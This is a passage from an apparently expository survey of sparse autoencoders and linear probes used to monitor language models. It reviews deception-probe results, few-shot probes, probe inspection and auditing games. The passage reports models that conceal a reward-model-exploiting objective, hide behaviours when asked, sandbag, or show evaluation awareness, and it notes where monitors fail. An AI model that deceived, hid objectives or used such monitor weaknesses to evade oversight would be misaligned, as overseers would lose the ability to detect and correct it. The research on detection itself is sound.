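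Features could still have an advantage for a monitor that averages over tokens. Suppose one token in a text of 100 has a raw score of 5 for some feature, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging the raw scores gives a d′ of 2.5. Suppose the autoencoder instead subtracts 1 from each raw score and sets negative results to zero before the monitor averages them. The noise almost never reaches 1, so the average activation is about 0.04 for this text and zero for a harmless one, and detection is nearly perfect.

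The order of the steps matters, however. If the designer averages the hidden states first, the raw score is only about 0.05, and the feature doesn't activate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes the features for each token and then averages them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents' use of tools, pools the hidden states and then passes the result through the autoencoder. Pooling first is risky if the evidence occupies only a few of the pooled tokens.

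The most direct comparison from 2026 is *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), which trained probes on 1,000 examples of lies by fabrication, omission and exaggeration. The probes used either hidden states from Gemma-2-27B or the sparse features computed from them. At test time, the paper averaged over the model's reply. To estimate how much information was available, it also trained a separate probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. This probe used the last token of a follow-up question about whether the reply had been deceptive.

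| Kind of lie | Hidden states | Features | Hidden states, trained on the test set's own kind | Features, trained on the test set's own kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to questions about hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

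The logistic regression AUROCs in the first two columns are similar, but mostly because both probes failed. Three of the four pairs are close to chance or below it, and two detectors that have learned nothing useful tend to have similar scores. The last two columns are more informative because they show that the dictionary kept nearly all the information a linear probe could use, so it was not the main obstacle here. Neither kind of probe learned enough from the training lies to detect most of the others, and turning hidden states into features did not fix that.

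### Learning from few examples

Feature probes like those of Kantamneni and colleagues need labels to choose the features and set the weights, even though the features already exist. Starting from existing features should still help a monitor for rare misbehaviour, which may have only a handful of examples to learn from.

Whole-layer probes also need surprisingly few examples of misbehaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained 13 kinds of probe, some on hidden states and some on 1,024 sparse features, with one to ten positive examples. Adding many ordinary examples, which are easy to collect, instead of matching the positives one for one raised the AUROC of the five best kinds by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge,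 so subtler misbehaviour might need more examples.

Using fewer inputs can help when examples are scarce. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) trained probes on 900 prompts to predict whether a model needed a tool to answer. A dense probe with 94,720 inputs reached an AUROC of 0.9998 on the training prompts but 0.880 on new ones. A sparse probe with 151 inputs reached 0.934 on new prompts. This is evidence for sparsity but not for sparse autoencoders, because the inputs were based on the model's own neurons. The two probes also used different kinds of measurement, so the number of inputs may not explain the whole difference.

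### Inspecting a probe

Smith and colleagues did find one good use for their dictionary, which was detecting differences in format between the harmful and harmless requests in their training set. The two kinds of request came from different collections, and only the harmless collection contained questions. One of the features that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. The team corrected this and other format differences before the main experiment, so the linear probe's near-perfect score partly depended on sparse features.

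Kantamneni and colleagues had similar success with a collection of human and AI-written texts. A feature that mostly responded to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI's texts more often ended with a full stop. But they could have found this without a dictionary, since an ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. Still, a list of named features makes it easier to notice unexpected problems. Smith and colleagues accept that running a probe over other text might have worked for them, but doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes.

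Features can also help correct a probe. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a classifier to identify people's professions from averaged hidden states. In the training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then read descriptions of the features that influenced the classifier and switched off those unrelated to profession.

| Accuracy for the worst-served group | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
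|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features switched off | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Chosen features switched off | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Chosen features switched off and classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |

The results in the last row are close to those of a classifier trained on balanced data. This correction needed no balanced data, but the person had to recognise that gender was irrelevant. Marks and colleagues did not compare their method with removing a supervised direction for gender, the obvious alternative.

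Describing the directions a probe uses may matter more than finding them with a sparse autoencoder. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used no sparse autoencoder. They used principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. They trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states, averaged over its replies in role-playing scenarios. A language model described each of the first 100 components from the examples at its two extremes, then rated how likely the component was to apply to other kinds of deception. Keeping only the 19 best-rated components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that concealed insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The selection used no examples from either test set. The evidence comes from one model and one training set.

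Some probes are hard to inspect this way. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), no feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the direction of an evaluation-awareness probe in a small Gemma model. A single feature with that similarity would account for only 4 per cent of the direction's squared length. Most of the features that differed strongly between test and deployment prompts represented formatting, which points to a possible flaw in the data but doesn't explain the probe. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that shortcuts in the data also affected feature-based classifiers for malicious prompts.

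### Searching for an unknown property

In all of these tests, researchers knew what they wanted to detect. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this explains most of the negative results. Researchers have to choose a concept before they train a probe, but they can use a dictionary to find concepts they hadn't thought of. For example, they can look for features that predict how many people click on a headline, without first guessing that surprise or protest might matter. They still need click data, but they don't need headlines labelled for surprise or protest.

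Safety researchers hope that a dictionary would reveal a dangerous tendency that no test had targeted. Shi and colleagues report that Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries with up to 33.5 million entries. These were selected successes, and the researchers did not measure how well the features would work in a monitor. A model that can discuss deception must represent it somehow, so finding a deception feature is not evidence that the model deceives.

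A better test is to hide something in a model and see whether auditors can find it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model trained to exploit biases in reward models, which are networks that score a chatbot's replies during training. The model also learned to conceal this objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts how four human teams investigated it. Because Anthropic had planted the objective, it could check the teams' answers, which is impossible in an ordinary audit.

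Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent, because human audits are too slow to keep pace with new models. In an example from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent got a hypothesis involving bottled water from interpretability tools and then checked it. Features can contribute to an audit even if they are unreliable detectors, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time needed to test it. But a test with one hidden objective cannot show how often an auditor needs such suggestions.

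Anthropic's *AuditBench* is a broader test. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it has learned not to disclose when asked directly. An investigator agent tries to identify the behaviour using different sets of tools. White-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, give access to the model's hidden states, while black-box tools only send prompts and examine the replies. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that white-box tools could help, but the agent did best with black-box ones. The benchmark measures the agent and its tools together, so a more skilled investigator might get more information from the sparse autoencoder features.

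*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help to explain behaviour that nobody had planted. Its system looked for unexpected replies from language models, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. Other agents had to predict the results of these edits, and those with tools for reading the model's hidden states did no better than those with only the transcript. The test covered only explaining surprising behaviour that had already been found, so features could still be useful for finding it. AuditBench comes closer to testing that, and there the agent learned more from prompting the model than from looking inside it. For now, an auditor has good reason to start with extensive prompting and to use features as a source of further ideas.
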